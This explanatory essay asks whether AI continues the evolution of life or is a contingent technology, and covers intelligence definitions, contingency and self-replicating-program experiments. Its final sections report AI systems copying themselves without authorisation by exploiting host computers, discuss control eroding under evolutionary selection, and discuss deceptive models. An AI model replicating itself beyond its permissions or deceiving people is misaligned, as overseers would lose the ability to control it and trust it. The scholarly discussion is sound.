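# Machine intelligence as an evolutionary outcome or a contingent human technology

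## The question and the three claims it contains

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that builds machines to do what once took a human or animal mind, such as recognising a face, playing chess or holding a conversation. Most AI systems now in use are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable settings, or parameters, whose values are learned from examples during training. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns to predict the next word of a text. Google had a conversational one, LaMDA, in 2021, and the wider public encountered the technology when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

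People who agree on those facts disagree about how to interpret them. Some see AI as a further stage of a process that began with life. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who has studied the origins of life and intelligence at Google, argues in *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence in the Antikythera series, that AI is another of the few great transitions in the history of life on Earth. The book's foreword raises the possibility that life, intelligence and technology are three names for the effects of one general process. Others see AI as a technology like the railway, whose existence, timing and character depended on decisions that particular people and institutions could have made differently. Each view combines several claims, and a person can consistently accept some and reject the rest.

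### What counts as intelligence

Most parties to the dispute define intelligence by what it does and leave open what it is made of. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports that Agüera y Arcas defines it as the ability to predict and influence the future. He connects the two in an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, where he describes the brain as an organ that predicts several possible futures, each conditional on something its owner might do, and picks the best one. On his view, the material is irrelevant. His *What is Intelligence?* (2025) draws an analogy with an artificial kidney built of carbon nanotubes, which is a kidney if it does a kidney's work.

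Computer scientists more often speak of goals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about one thousandth and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth, so simple environments count most, but every computable environment counts a little. No procedure can compute K in general, so real tests can only approximate the formula. Its general idea is still widely shared. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes many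 definitions by other people that also describe intelligence in terms of reaching goals or doing well at many tasks.

Agüera y Arcas holds that prediction and intelligence are equivalent. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six families of definition and finds the predictive kind strong but incomplete, because it does not explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit. Chen therefore adds the ability to gain from one's predictions. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* is an article on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superhuman AI. It similarly separates prediction from steering, which means bringing about a chosen outcome.

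These definitions do not require consciousness or any likeness to human beings. Legg and Hutter also exclude inner workings, which exposes them to an old objection from the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle. A machine that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would pass any test of behaviour, but on their view it would have no real intelligence. Efficiency does not count either. Legg and Hutter say that a rat that could learn and solve problems like a person would be as intelligent as the person, and that its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent.

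The most important thing the definitions leave out is the choice of goal. Two good forecasters with the same information will tend towards the same forecasts, because there is only one world to check them against, whereas two good generals may be trying to win the same war for opposite sides. If Anyone Builds It summarises the contrast as "Accuracy converges; steering does not." Evidence that intelligence tends to appear would therefore tell us little about what any intelligent thing will want. The breadth of the definitions also matters, because the broader the definition, the easier it is to argue that something was bound to meet it. The same site counts even the stock market as doing the work of prediction in a narrow domain.

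### Search, and who sets the criterion

In this report, a search is any process that generates candidates and keeps some of them by a criterion. Natural selection is a search because organisms vary, they pass on some of their variations, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. The criterion is reproduction in the organism's surroundings. Nobody sets it, and it changes when those surroundings change, including when other organisms evolve.

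Gradient descent, the procedure behind most neural networks, fits the word a little more loosely, because it holds a single candidate and keeps adjusting it. Engineers first choose a loss function L, which gives a number for how badly the network does on the training examples. The procedure then repeats one step:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

The symbol θ stands for the list of parameters, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. Suppose there is one parameter, the loss is (θ − 3)², θ starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The slope at 0 is −6, so θ moves to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so θ moves to 1.08, and further steps bring it ever closer to 3. Training a real network adjusts billions of parameters at once in this way, using a loss that people write explicitly.

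The reward engineers choose affects what a machine learns. Suppose a machine must estimate the probability of an event that happens eight times in ten. If its reward is proportional to the probability it gave to whatever happened, it averages 0.8 by always saying 100 percent, but only 0.68 by saying 80 percent, the true probability. (If Anyone Builds It, the source of this example, gives 0.64 because it omits the 0.04 from the times the event doesn't happen.) Training on that reward makes the machine overconfident. Engineers instead train predictive models by scoring the logarithm of the probability, which makes the true probability the best answer.

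Engineering is a search in which people propose designs, try them and keep the ones that serve their purpose, and they can change that purpose partway through. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, treats AI research as this kind of search. Some network designs and training methods persist from paper to paper, changing as they go, while researchers optimise an implicit criterion. He thinks fashion plays a part and may keep the field refining existing models when better ones lie elsewhere. In present AI, this human search takes place outside the mechanical search of gradient descent, since people choose the network, the data and the loss before gradient descent starts.

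How a search works does not determine where its selection criterion comes from. Evolutionary algorithms, which Hannun also discusses, copy mutation, recombination and reproduction from natural selection, but a programmer usually writes the fitness measure by hand.

### Three claims that come apart

The **continuity claim** is that AI belongs to the same process that produced life and animal intelligence. The **convergence claim** is that intelligence has features that many independent searches, biological or artificial, would arrive at. The **inevitability claim** is that a technological civilisation will build machine intelligence whatever choices its members make. Writers easily move from the first claim to the second and from the second to the third, but neither inference is valid.

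Continuity does not imply convergence, because an unbroken lineage can produce flukes. Wong's *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability* discusses an example from a long-running experiment on the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Twelve initially identical populations lived on a little glucose in a medium that also contained citrate, which they could not use as food in the presence of oxygen. After about 31,500 generations, one population became able to feed on citrate, and its numbers grew sharply. The other eleven had the same ancestor and surroundings but had not developed this ability. The citrate-eaters are fully continuous with the rest of life, but evolution did not reliably produce their ability. AI could likewise be a natural continuation of evolution without being an outcome that evolution reliably produces.

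Convergence also does not imply inevitability, because it concerns what a search finds if it runs. *Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty 2006) describes the *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, which the biologist Jonathan Losos and his colleagues studied. Each island has a short-legged, slow-moving type suited to twigs and a longer-legged type that runs on tree trunks and the ground. This is good evidence that such lizards, living among such trees, tend towards the same forms, but an island that no lizard reaches will have neither. Likewise, even if every large enough network trained on enough text learns to converse, a civilisation that never paid for such a network would not have one, and a civilisation that banned them for a century would go that century without one.

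The inevitability claim could also hold without the convergence claim. If every technological civilisation eventually copied its own brains into machines, machine intelligence would be inevitable, but we would learn nothing from it about what independent searches have in common.

### Two senses of contingency

An outcome is contingent to the degree that it would have been different if earlier events or choices had been different. This everyday definition obscures a distinction that Beatty drew from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of replaying the tape of life.

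In Beatty's unpredictability sense of contingency, the starting conditions do not guarantee the result. Identical ancestors in identical environments may still evolve differently, because mutations occur at random and their order affects what natural selection can do next.

In the causal-dependence sense, different starting points lead to different outcomes. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip and carries no trace of where it began. Whales do carry traces of their origins. They lack legs for reasons similar to those for fish, but they still have rudimentary pelvises because they descend from four-legged animals. The senses are compatible, and Beatty suggests combining them, so that earlier events are necessary for the outcome but not sufficient to bring it about.

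Causal dependence alone does not make an outcome contingent. Wong points out that an outcome can depend on an earlier event and still be inevitable, if the earlier event was itself bound to happen. *The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) lists what led to digital AI on Earth, including DNA, one lineage of primates, the industrial revolution, semiconductor physics and the economic incentives for large-scale computing. The list is fair as history, but if any industrial civilisation would eventually develop semiconductors, AI's dependence on them does not make it less certain. To show that AI might not have existed, one also needs to know how likely each thing on the list was, and whether some other route would have led to AI.

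### Counting restarted histories

Wong's remedy is to treat contingency as a probability within a stated range of scenarios, and a simple measure follows from it. Choose a date t and imagine restarting the world from that date many times, with chance events and human choices free to fall out afresh. Then:

s(O, t, T) = the share of histories restarted at t in which outcome O occurs by time T

The outcome's degree of contingency is 1 − s. Anyone using this measure has to specify what can vary between restarts. Identical restarts test for unpredictability. To test for causal dependence, one deliberately alters something, for example by removing a war or a discovery, and checks whether s changes.

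Researchers have run this experiment with bacteria. The team running the *E. coli* study had frozen samples every 500 generations, so Zachary Blount and his colleagues could thaw ancestors of the citrate-eaters and let them evolve again. Ancestors from after about generation 20,000 repeatedly evolved the ability to eat citrate, while earlier ones never did in a large number of trials. The researchers inferred that a rare mutation at around that point had made the later change possible. The share of restarts that produced citrate-eaters was thus zero from an earlier date and small, but above zero, from a later one.

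For AI the numbers can only be invented, and **every figure in the following example is illustrative**. Let t be 1900.

The first claim is *some learning machine within 1,000 years*. Suppose that in any decade when nobody has yet built one, there is a 5 percent chance that somebody will. The chance that a hundred decades pass without one is then 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.006, so s is about 0.994. If one history in twenty suffers an early collapse or enforces a lasting ban, s drops to about 0.94. Over the first 120 years, leaving collapses and bans aside, the same 5 percent gives a probability of only 0.46. Any constant chance per decade, however small, makes a learning machine nearly certain if the deadline is far enough away, so a sceptic about inevitability should question the assumption that the chance stays constant.

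*A large language model by 2022* requires several steps, and its probability is the product of each step's probability given the earlier ones. Suppose electronic computers arrive in time in 0.7 of histories, cheap chips that do many calculations in parallel follow in 0.4 of those, an enormous stock of digital text exists in 0.7 of what remains, and in half of the rest somebody finds a suitable network design and pays to train it at scale. The product is 0.098, or about one history in ten. Any other route to the same result would add its own probability to this total. If history restarts in 2015 with the first three steps already complete, s is 0.5.

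*A particular company's assistant*, such as ChatGPT, also requires OpenAI, whose founders had not been born in 1900. If we allow one chance in a thousand that the same firm forms and releases the same product, which is surely generous, s is about one in 10,000.

The three outcomes differ in their deadlines and in how specifically they are described. Adding detail to a description can never raise s, because every history that contains ChatGPT contains a large language model, but a history can contain a large language model without ChatGPT. Similarly, the twig type of lizard lives on all four islands, while no single species lives on more than one. Singh and colleagues make much the same distinction for AI. They think that broad classes, such as systems that model their surroundings and plan with the model, may be widely reachable, and that the path taken on Earth was contingent in its fine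 details. They leave open whether the broad classes are typical across possible histories.

Many disputes about whether AI "had to happen" are therefore between people using different values of O and T. A historian who shows that one firm's product depended on a chance meeting has not weakened the claim about 1,000 years. Establishing that claim would not explain what happened in 2022 either. Since nobody can rerun history from 1900, estimates of s for human history must rest on indirect evidence, mainly how often separate lineages or inventors have reached the same result.

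## The argument that machine intelligence continues the evolution of life

The continuity claim does not depend on counting separate lineages. It needs one unbroken history and a good reason to treat everything in that history as a single process. Agüera y Arcas makes a detailed case for it in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), which starts with the chemistry of the early Earth and only later arrives at chatbots. He explained the order to Poggio Lab. Bacteria and mushrooms also model their surroundings and act to stay alive, so on his definition the origin of intelligence and the origin of life become the same question. Agüera y Arcas (2025) gives a shorter version in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

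1. Living things construct themselves. They grow, heal and reproduce.
2. To do so and keep evolving, they need a stored description of themselves and machinery that reads it. Machinery that can build whatever the description specifies is a universal computer, so life is a form of computation.
3. The same computation can run on many materials, so living functions can too.
4. Intelligence is a function of this kind: it predicts and influences its owner's future.
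5. Technology also consists of functions, and it belongs to a larger system of people and machines that reproduces itself.
6. AI is therefore a recent part of the history of life.

He means this literally. In the Harvard Gazette's report, he says brains are computers, not merely like them. Most of the technical evidence concerns the link between life and computation, and it comes from a 1940s design and a 2020s computer experiment.

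### Von Neumann's self-building machine

The mathematician John von Neumann wondered how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. A seed crystal copies itself by acting as a template for the material that settles around it, but a machine with internal parts can't be its own template. Antikythera's *Origins*, the first chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book, describes how von Neumann pictured the problem, in which a machine paddles around a reservoir of floating standard parts and has to assemble a copy of itself from them.

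His solution has three components. Machine A, the constructor, reads a tape of instructions and builds whatever they describe. Machine B copies a tape, mark by mark, without interpreting it. The tape carries the instructions for building A and B. Reproduction then goes as follows:

- A reads the tape and builds a new A and a new B.
- B copies the tape.
- The new machines receive the copied tape, and can now do the same again.

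The design works because it uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. Von Neumann's tape describes only the machinery, because a tape that also described itself would need a description of that description, and so on without end. The design also allows evolution, since a change on the tape affects what A builds and passes to the next generation, while damage to A's arm is not inherited. The tape can also specify machinery that has nothing to do with reproduction, so a machine can have descendants more elaborate than itself.

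Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and living cells fit the scheme well. DNA is the tape. Machine B is DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA, and machine A is the ribosome, which assembles proteins by following genetic instructions. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that this comparison is loose, since a ribosome is only one part of the cell's constructor. Von Neumann also designed a version for a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that all change at once, each according to its own state and its neighbours'. Nobody ran one until 1994. Agüera y Arcas writes in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* that the machine occupied 6,329 squares, read a tape 145,315 squares long and took 63 billion time steps to copy itself.

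In 1936, Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can read a description of any computing machine from its tape and do what that machine would do. Von Neumann's constructor similarly reads a description of a machine, but builds it from physical parts, and he designed it to perform any computation as well. Agüera y Arcas concludes that a universal constructor is a universal Turing machine with a body.

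This shows that a universal computer can be enough for replication, but not that replication needs one. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, point to simpler patterns, such as Langton's loops, which copy themselves without being able to run every computation. They also prove that the ability to compute does not guarantee the ability to replicate, so a universe could allow every possible computation and still contain no life. Their automaton can host a universal computer, but its computing heads stop as soon as they come near one another or reach a square that another head has marked, so no active pattern can multiply without limit.

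Agüera y Arcas can retreat to the narrower claim, made in Antikythera's *Survival*, that open-ended evolution needs a von Neumann constructor. This is plausible, since heritable instructions for building arbitrary machinery are a large advantage. But von Neumann's design is an example of how to get such evolution, which doesn't show that there is no other way.

### Programs that begin to copy themselves

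Von Neumann designed his replicator by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether one could arise without a designer. They used BFF, a modified version of the deliberately minimal programming language Brainfuck. BFF has ten commands. Four move two pointers left or right along a tape, two raise or lower a number by one, two copy a number from one pointer's position to the other's, and two make loops. Commands and data share the same tape, so a running program can rewrite itself.

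The experiment began with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values are commands, so most of the initial bytes did nothing. In each round, or epoch, the software picked random pairs, joined each pair into a 128-byte program, ran it for a limited time, cut it in half again and returned the halves to the "soup". No scoring rule favoured any program. A program that happened to copy itself over its partner left two copies in the soup.

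To detect a takeover by replicators, the team used a quantity they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = H − K/n

H is the information per byte, in bits, expected from the frequencies of the byte values alone. K is the shortest description length, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, but for the entire soup, and n is the soup's length in bytes. The team approximated K by the soup's size after compression with ordinary software. In a random soup, H is 8 and compression saves nothing, so the result is 8 − 8 = 0. If the soup is filled with copies of a 64-byte program whose bytes are all different, H is 6, because 2⁶ = 64, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the result is close to 6. A soup of all zeros scores 0, which is appropriate because it is orderly but not complex.

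Of 1,000 runs, about 40 percent showed a takeover within 16,000 epochs. In the notation used earlier for restarted histories, s was about 0.4, and here the researchers could actually do the restarting. They also ran several controls:

- With random mutation switched off, takeovers happened about as often as before. When the team also fixed the order of the pairings in advance, the share rose to roughly 50 percent.
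- When runs stopped after 128 epochs, only 3 in 1,000 showed a takeover, so replicators in the initial random material could not explain the main result.
- When the team planted one hand-written replicator, it took over within 128 epochs in 22 percent of runs. Most lone replicators evidently perish before they can spread.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators came mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other. The book also describes short scraps of code that copy themselves badly, then merge with other scraps into something that copies better. Agüera y Arcas compares this with symbiogenesis, the formation of a new kind of organism by merger, which the biologist Lynn Margulis championed. Its best-known example is the bacterium that came to live inside another cell and became the mitochondrion. He thinks mergers contribute more than mutation to evolutionary innovation.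 Mergers would also explain why complex life came after simple life, since the parts have to exist before the whole.

A follow-up co-written by Agüera y Arcas has since weakened this part of the account. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs individual programs against random material for five generations, in several parallel trials, and checks whether most of each program's bytes survive in place. This let them distinguish a replicator's first appearance from its later takeover, and compare BFF with simpler ways of generating programs.

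| How new programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in BFF | 5 million |
| Fresh random programs, every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| Fresh random programs, about half the bytes commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |
| Mutation of 1 byte in 100 at a time, every value equally likely | 440 million |
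| Mutation of 1 byte in 200 at a time, with commands and 64 favoured | 1.9 million |

The value 64 helps by making it easier to set the two pointers at the same place in the two halves of the joined program. Interaction beats untuned mutation by a factor of almost 90, but mutation with a crude adjustment to the mix of bytes beats interaction. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled any interaction that merged pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over the soup. So merging matters for the spread of replicators in BFF but is not necessary for their origin.

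The team still believes, on other evidence, that living things make powerful use of recombination, but no longer considers BFF a good model of it. Agüera y Arcas conceded something similar to Poggio Lab, while stressing that replicators do not need mutation to appear. He also said that his theory is not yet mathematically rigorous, and compared its state to the study of steam engines before physicists understood heat.

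### Whether the experimenters made copying too easy

BFF has commands for copying. Every program is the same length, its partner is always beside it, and running code uses no energy. A critic can fairly say that the experimenters chose a world in which only a few bytes had to come together by chance to make a replicator.

Their own results with other languages support the critic. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, no replicators emerged even after billions of executions. SUBLEQ can compute anything BFF can, and a hand-written replicator often takes over a SUBLEQ soup. But the shortest one the team managed to write was 60 bytes, or 25 bytes in a variant they designed to make copying easier.

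A rough calculation shows why length matters so much. The chance that three particular bytes all have the right value is one in 256³, or about one in 17 million, which is close to the observed rate of one replicator in 29 million random programs. If all 25 bytes of the shorter SUBLEQ replicator had to be right, the odds would be about one in 10⁶⁰. The true odds must be better because many variants would work, but they could be enormously better and still be too low to expect one by chance.

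The defenders' best evidence is that replicators also appeared on a simulated Zilog Z80, a commercial chip from 1976 that was not designed for origin-of-life experiments. The choice of set-up still helped, because the Z80 has instructions that copy whole blocks of memory, and the simulation initially set one of the chip's simplest storage commands to write to the neighbouring program.

Replicators might also form easily in chemistry. Agüera y Arcas told Poggio Lab about a recent paper in *Science* on a fairly short RNA sequence that can replicate itself, and he thinks random reactions could have produced something similar on the early Earth. If he is right, BFF is a reasonable model of early chemistry, but SUBLEQ is a better one if useful replicators were much longer. Computer experiments can show how the odds of a replicator arising depend on the length of the shortest one, but measuring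 that length in chemistry requires chemical experiments.

The book's conclusion that life arises wherever there is computation, some randomness and enough time therefore looks too strong. SUBLEQ had both computation and randomness, and "enough time" may be longer than the age of the universe.

### What the word "computation" excludes

A more general worry about calling life computation is that the term may apply to everything. If a physical system computes whenever somebody can match its states to the steps of a program, then a rock can play chess, because somebody can pair each successive arrangement of its atoms with the next position in a game. By that standard, saying that life computes tells us nothing about life.

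Cotler and colleagues propose a solution. Any claim that a system computes depends on an encoder, which turns a problem into a physical state, and a decoder, which turns a later state into an answer. They require both to be computationally simpler than the computation credited to the system. The rock fails this test because whoever writes the pairing has to work out the whole game first. Cells do much better because the table that pairs three-letter stretches of genetic code with amino acids fits on one page, and the cell does the rest of the work.

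So "computation" need not be a meaningless word. Agüera y Arcas himself says that water molecules alone can't compute in general. He uses the word "function" more loosely. In everyday speech, a kidney's function is to filter urea from the blood. In computer science, a function is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as 3 into 9. He treats biological functions as functions in the computer science sense, and infers that they don't depend on the material that carries them out. His example is that human cells can produce the energy-carrying molecule ATP with or without oxygen, and the rest of the body can use it either way.

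John Searle objected to this kind of inference that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. A perfect simulation of a kidney also cleans no blood. An artificial kidney has to move real urea, which rules out most materials. The objection has less force where the product is information, since a chess move worked out by a program is as good as one a person thought of. A computer can therefore have intelligence if intelligence consists of predictions and choices, but computing is not enough if it also requires feelings or a body with needs. Agüera y Arcas holds that computing is enough even for consciousness, which he explains as a capacity to model other minds and one's own. Someone who rejects that account of consciousness can still accept that machines predict.

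### From copying to prediction

BFF does not test its programs for intelligence. They do not have to find food, remember a place or anticipate a change in the weather. After a takeover, their code often becomes longer and more elaborate, and some of it makes copying more robust against mutation. These changes improve copying, but neither paper measured whether any program could predict something about its surroundings.

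Agüera y Arcas connects life and intelligence with an evolutionary argument. In *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), he says that something that copies itself in a changing environment, especially one with other life, benefits from responding and making predictions. This is a sensible account of why prediction is useful. A bacterium that swims towards more sugar does better than one that drifts. But a useful ability can still require a lot of resources, or be impossible for a lineage to evolve from its starting point, and bacteria have flourished for billions of years without brains. The argument explains how selection can favour a little prediction, but it doesn't establish how often evolution goes on to produce much more.

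### Technology as part of the living system

Even if life is computational and intelligence is predictive, AI could still be separate from life, because people make it in factories and it has no offspring. Agüera y Arcas concedes that hardware and software generally can't reproduce, grow or heal on their own. He responds by looking at a larger unit. A kidney can't reproduce on its own either, but bodies with kidneys do. He argues that cochlear implants are also being reproduced, since there are more of them this year than last.

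In 1981 the astronomer Robert Jastrow called people the reproductive organs of the computer. Agüera y Arcas thinks this is not quite right, because it takes machines as well as people to make machines. People also depend on machines, since today's eight billion people could not survive without tractors, trucks and pumps. He therefore treats people and technology as one living system, and AI as its latest major evolutionary transition.

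Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology who directs Antikythera and has written with Agüera y Arcas, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He regards making things artificial as an evolutionary strategy in which living things benefit from remaking their surroundings, and he thinks humans have extended this strategy to intelligence. On this view, "artificial" describes how something came about, and artificial things are still part of nature. Bratton emphasizes deliberate making more than Agüera y Arcas does, and one could accept his argument without believing that cells are computers.

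The physicist and astrobiologist Sara Walker also counts technology, including AI, as part of life, mainly because of its history. A satellite, for example, is too complicated to form by chance, so its existence depends on a long lineage of living things and ideas that accumulated the information needed to build it. Agüera y Arcas puts more weight on what a system does now, especially whether it actively maintains itself.

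Walker and Agüera y Arcas agree that AI belongs to life, but their disagreement about whether the Earth is alive shows that they define life differently. According to Antikythera, Walker thinks the Earth as a whole is not alive, because there is only one of it, but would become alive if its inhabitants reproduced it by colonising another planet. Agüera y Arcas thinks the Earth is already alive, because it regulates itself. He cites Daisyworld, a simulated planet with black daisies that absorb sunlight and white ones that reflect it. As the two populations grow and shrink, they keep the temperature near the daisies' optimum even while the sunlight doubles.

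A boundary drawn around people and their tools together includes everything people make. Spoons also become more numerous with human help, and they are as much a part of the technological system as language models. If AI is part of life only in that sense, the continuity claim is true but not very informative. A language model differs from a spoon in that it predicts, and this depends on how the model works, regardless of where one draws the boundary.

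### Whose goals they are

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues that present AI systems are not agents. Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the activity of a living body, object on similar grounds. A bacterium has to keep making its membrane and enzymes or it dies, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone thinks. Nothing is good or bad for a language model in this way. Engineers choose its loss function, other people supply its electricity, and its parameters are unchanged after a month without power. Jaeger adds that an organism has to work out for itself what matters in an open-ended world, whereas an algorithm works on a problem that somebody has already framed.

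*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) gives examples of what such self-maintenance can do in animals. In one, experimenters placed tadpoles' eyes on their tails. The eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw. In another, flatworms whose heads disintegrated in a barium solution grew new heads that tolerated barium. This kind of continuous reconstruction is one of five principles that Pezzulo and Levin contrast with current approaches to AI.

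Agüera y Arcas replies that self-sufficiency is too strict a test. Parasites need hosts, animals need food, and mules are sterile, yet all are alive. This is a good defence of the claim that AI is part of a living system. It is weaker support for the claim that AI has goals of its own, because a kidney is also part of a living system but serves the body's ends.

Pezzulo and Levin want engineers to build the missing principles into machines, which suggests a different reply. Some AI agents already keep notes in files to make up for their lack of long-term memory, as Agüera y Arcas told Poggio Lab, but keeping notes is far from having a body that repairs itself. A machine that had to obtain its own power and replace its own parts would meet much of the enactivist objection. Jaeger doubts that any algorithm could do this, because he thinks real agency is not computational.

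It also matters what "goal" means. Natural selection gave the bacterium its tendency to value sugar, much as training gives a chess program its tendency to win. Pezzulo and Levin use the word for any state that a system steers towards, and in this sense the chess program has a goal. But it has no goal whose failure would be bad for the program itself. This is a reason to doubt that it is a living agent with interests, even though it can beat most people at chess.

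## Whether AI systems evolve in the biologist's sense

When people say that cars, fashions or chatbots evolve, they usually mean only that these things change. Biologists define evolution more strictly, but their definition does not require DNA or life, so one can apply it to AI without first deciding whether a program could be alive.

### The conditions for natural selection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

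- The members of a population differ from one another (variation).
- Some variants survive and reproduce at a higher rate than others (differential fitness).
- Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

A set of things that meets all three conditions is a Darwinian population. Lewontin pointed out that the conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance would satisfy them as well as genetic inheritance. One of his examples was a test tube containing RNA, the raw materials to make more, and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, including one that resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and ordinary RNA every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, one ordinary molecule would become about a thousand in 41 minutes, and one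 resistant molecule would become about 1.5 million. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so resistance gave no advantage.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) corrects the third condition by requiring the trait, rather than fitness, to be heritable. If tall parents have more children than short ones, and children take after their parents in height, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting how many children people have. He also holds that variation need not be random and that selection by people counts, so designed changes and deliberate breeding do not rule AI out. But natural selection also requires the survivors to reproduce, so killing off the weak is not enough.

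### Released models, open weights and self-copying agents

AI systems meet these conditions to different degrees. Some companies keep a model's parameters, or weights, private and release a new version every few months. Others publish the weights so that anyone can copy and change the model. Both kinds of model can run agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and some agents can start copies of themselves.

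| Condition | Model retrained and released in versions | Open-weight models that users modify | Agents that can start copies of themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Engineers try different designs, data and training methods | Users retrain, merge and extend the models | None if the copies are exact, some if an agent's instructions, notes or code can change |
| Heredity | Loose, since a new version may keep its predecessor's methods but not its parameters | Close, since a modified copy starts from the original's parameters | Close, if each copy keeps earlier changes |
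| Differential fitness | The company decides which designs to develop | Many users decide which models to copy and modify | Copies that obtain more computing time could multiply without anyone choosing them |

Models developed by companies are the hardest to classify. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks writes in *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI can meet Lewontin's minimal conditions but consider it a marginal case. Companies borrow improvements from each other, so lines of descent mix. Engineers also replace whole designs at once and can partly foresee the results. GPT-5, for example, did not arise through competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

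Whether AI systems evolve in the biologist's sense depends largely on what counts as an individual. If every version is an individual, there is a small population with a messy family tree. If the product is one system that its makers keep updating, there is no population, and the updates are more like a single animal learning. The millions of copies that serve users don't form an evolving population either, because they are identical. Retiring an old model contributes to evolution only if the models that remain leave descendants.

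Open-weight models better fit the biologist's sense of evolution. When a user retrains a published model on medical questions, the result resembles its parent far more than it resembles a rival's model, and other users may modify it in turn. A model can have many descendants or none, depending on its popularity.

Self-copying agents could fit best, but copying is not enough. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal because they copy themselves without mutating. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, warn that AI systems capable of full Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which they copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. Müller and colleagues say this ability is not yet a result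 of evolution. It provides the reproduction that natural selection would need, but there is still no evidence of changes that persist over many rounds of copying and affect which copies spread.

### Who controls reproduction

Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criterion and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. Both can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they favour different traits. Breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from breeding, so many breeds have become gentle. Tierra, a simulated world whose programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, has no breeder. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra has produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception. The BFF soups were also ecosystems in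 this sense.

One intermediate case in current AI development is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, selects one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Test results largely determine which agents have offspring. Müller and colleagues think such methods are getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving coding problems, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. Given how the system works, he is right to call this breeding.

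They disagree more sharply about open-weight models. Müller and colleagues compare the spread of these models to ecology, because the models are easy to copy and many users and competitors influence which ones spread. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a central plan. His comparison seems better as long as a person decides to make each copy. But many breeders can still produce a result that none of them wanted. If users favour whichever chatbot is hardest to stop using, chatbots in general may become more addictive even though nobody intended it.

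They also disagree about whether breeding can stay under control. Farmers select for milk or fur, which have little effect on an animal's ability to escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability. Müller and colleagues expect this to erode control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is good evidence that ability does not automatically bring a desire to escape, but weak evidence about agents that can write software and use other computers, because a chess program has no way to act outside the game.

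Deceptive behaviour in today's models does not show that they are already evolving. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry contrasts a language model with a moth whose wing pattern fools predators. The pattern spread because moths that had it left more offspring. A language model can lie because it learned from human writing, which contains many lies. This would be natural selection only if deceptive models left more descendants than honest ones over many generations, and developers currently try to train deception out.

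How AI evolves therefore depends partly on human choices. Suppose two countries build the same agent. One allows it to rent servers and start modified copies, and the other requires a person to approve every copy. The first country has created the conditions for an ecosystem, while the second has kept a breeder's control. Steels says in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research) that AI development will inevitably draw on the power of evolution. Even if he is right, that could happen through breeding under human control.

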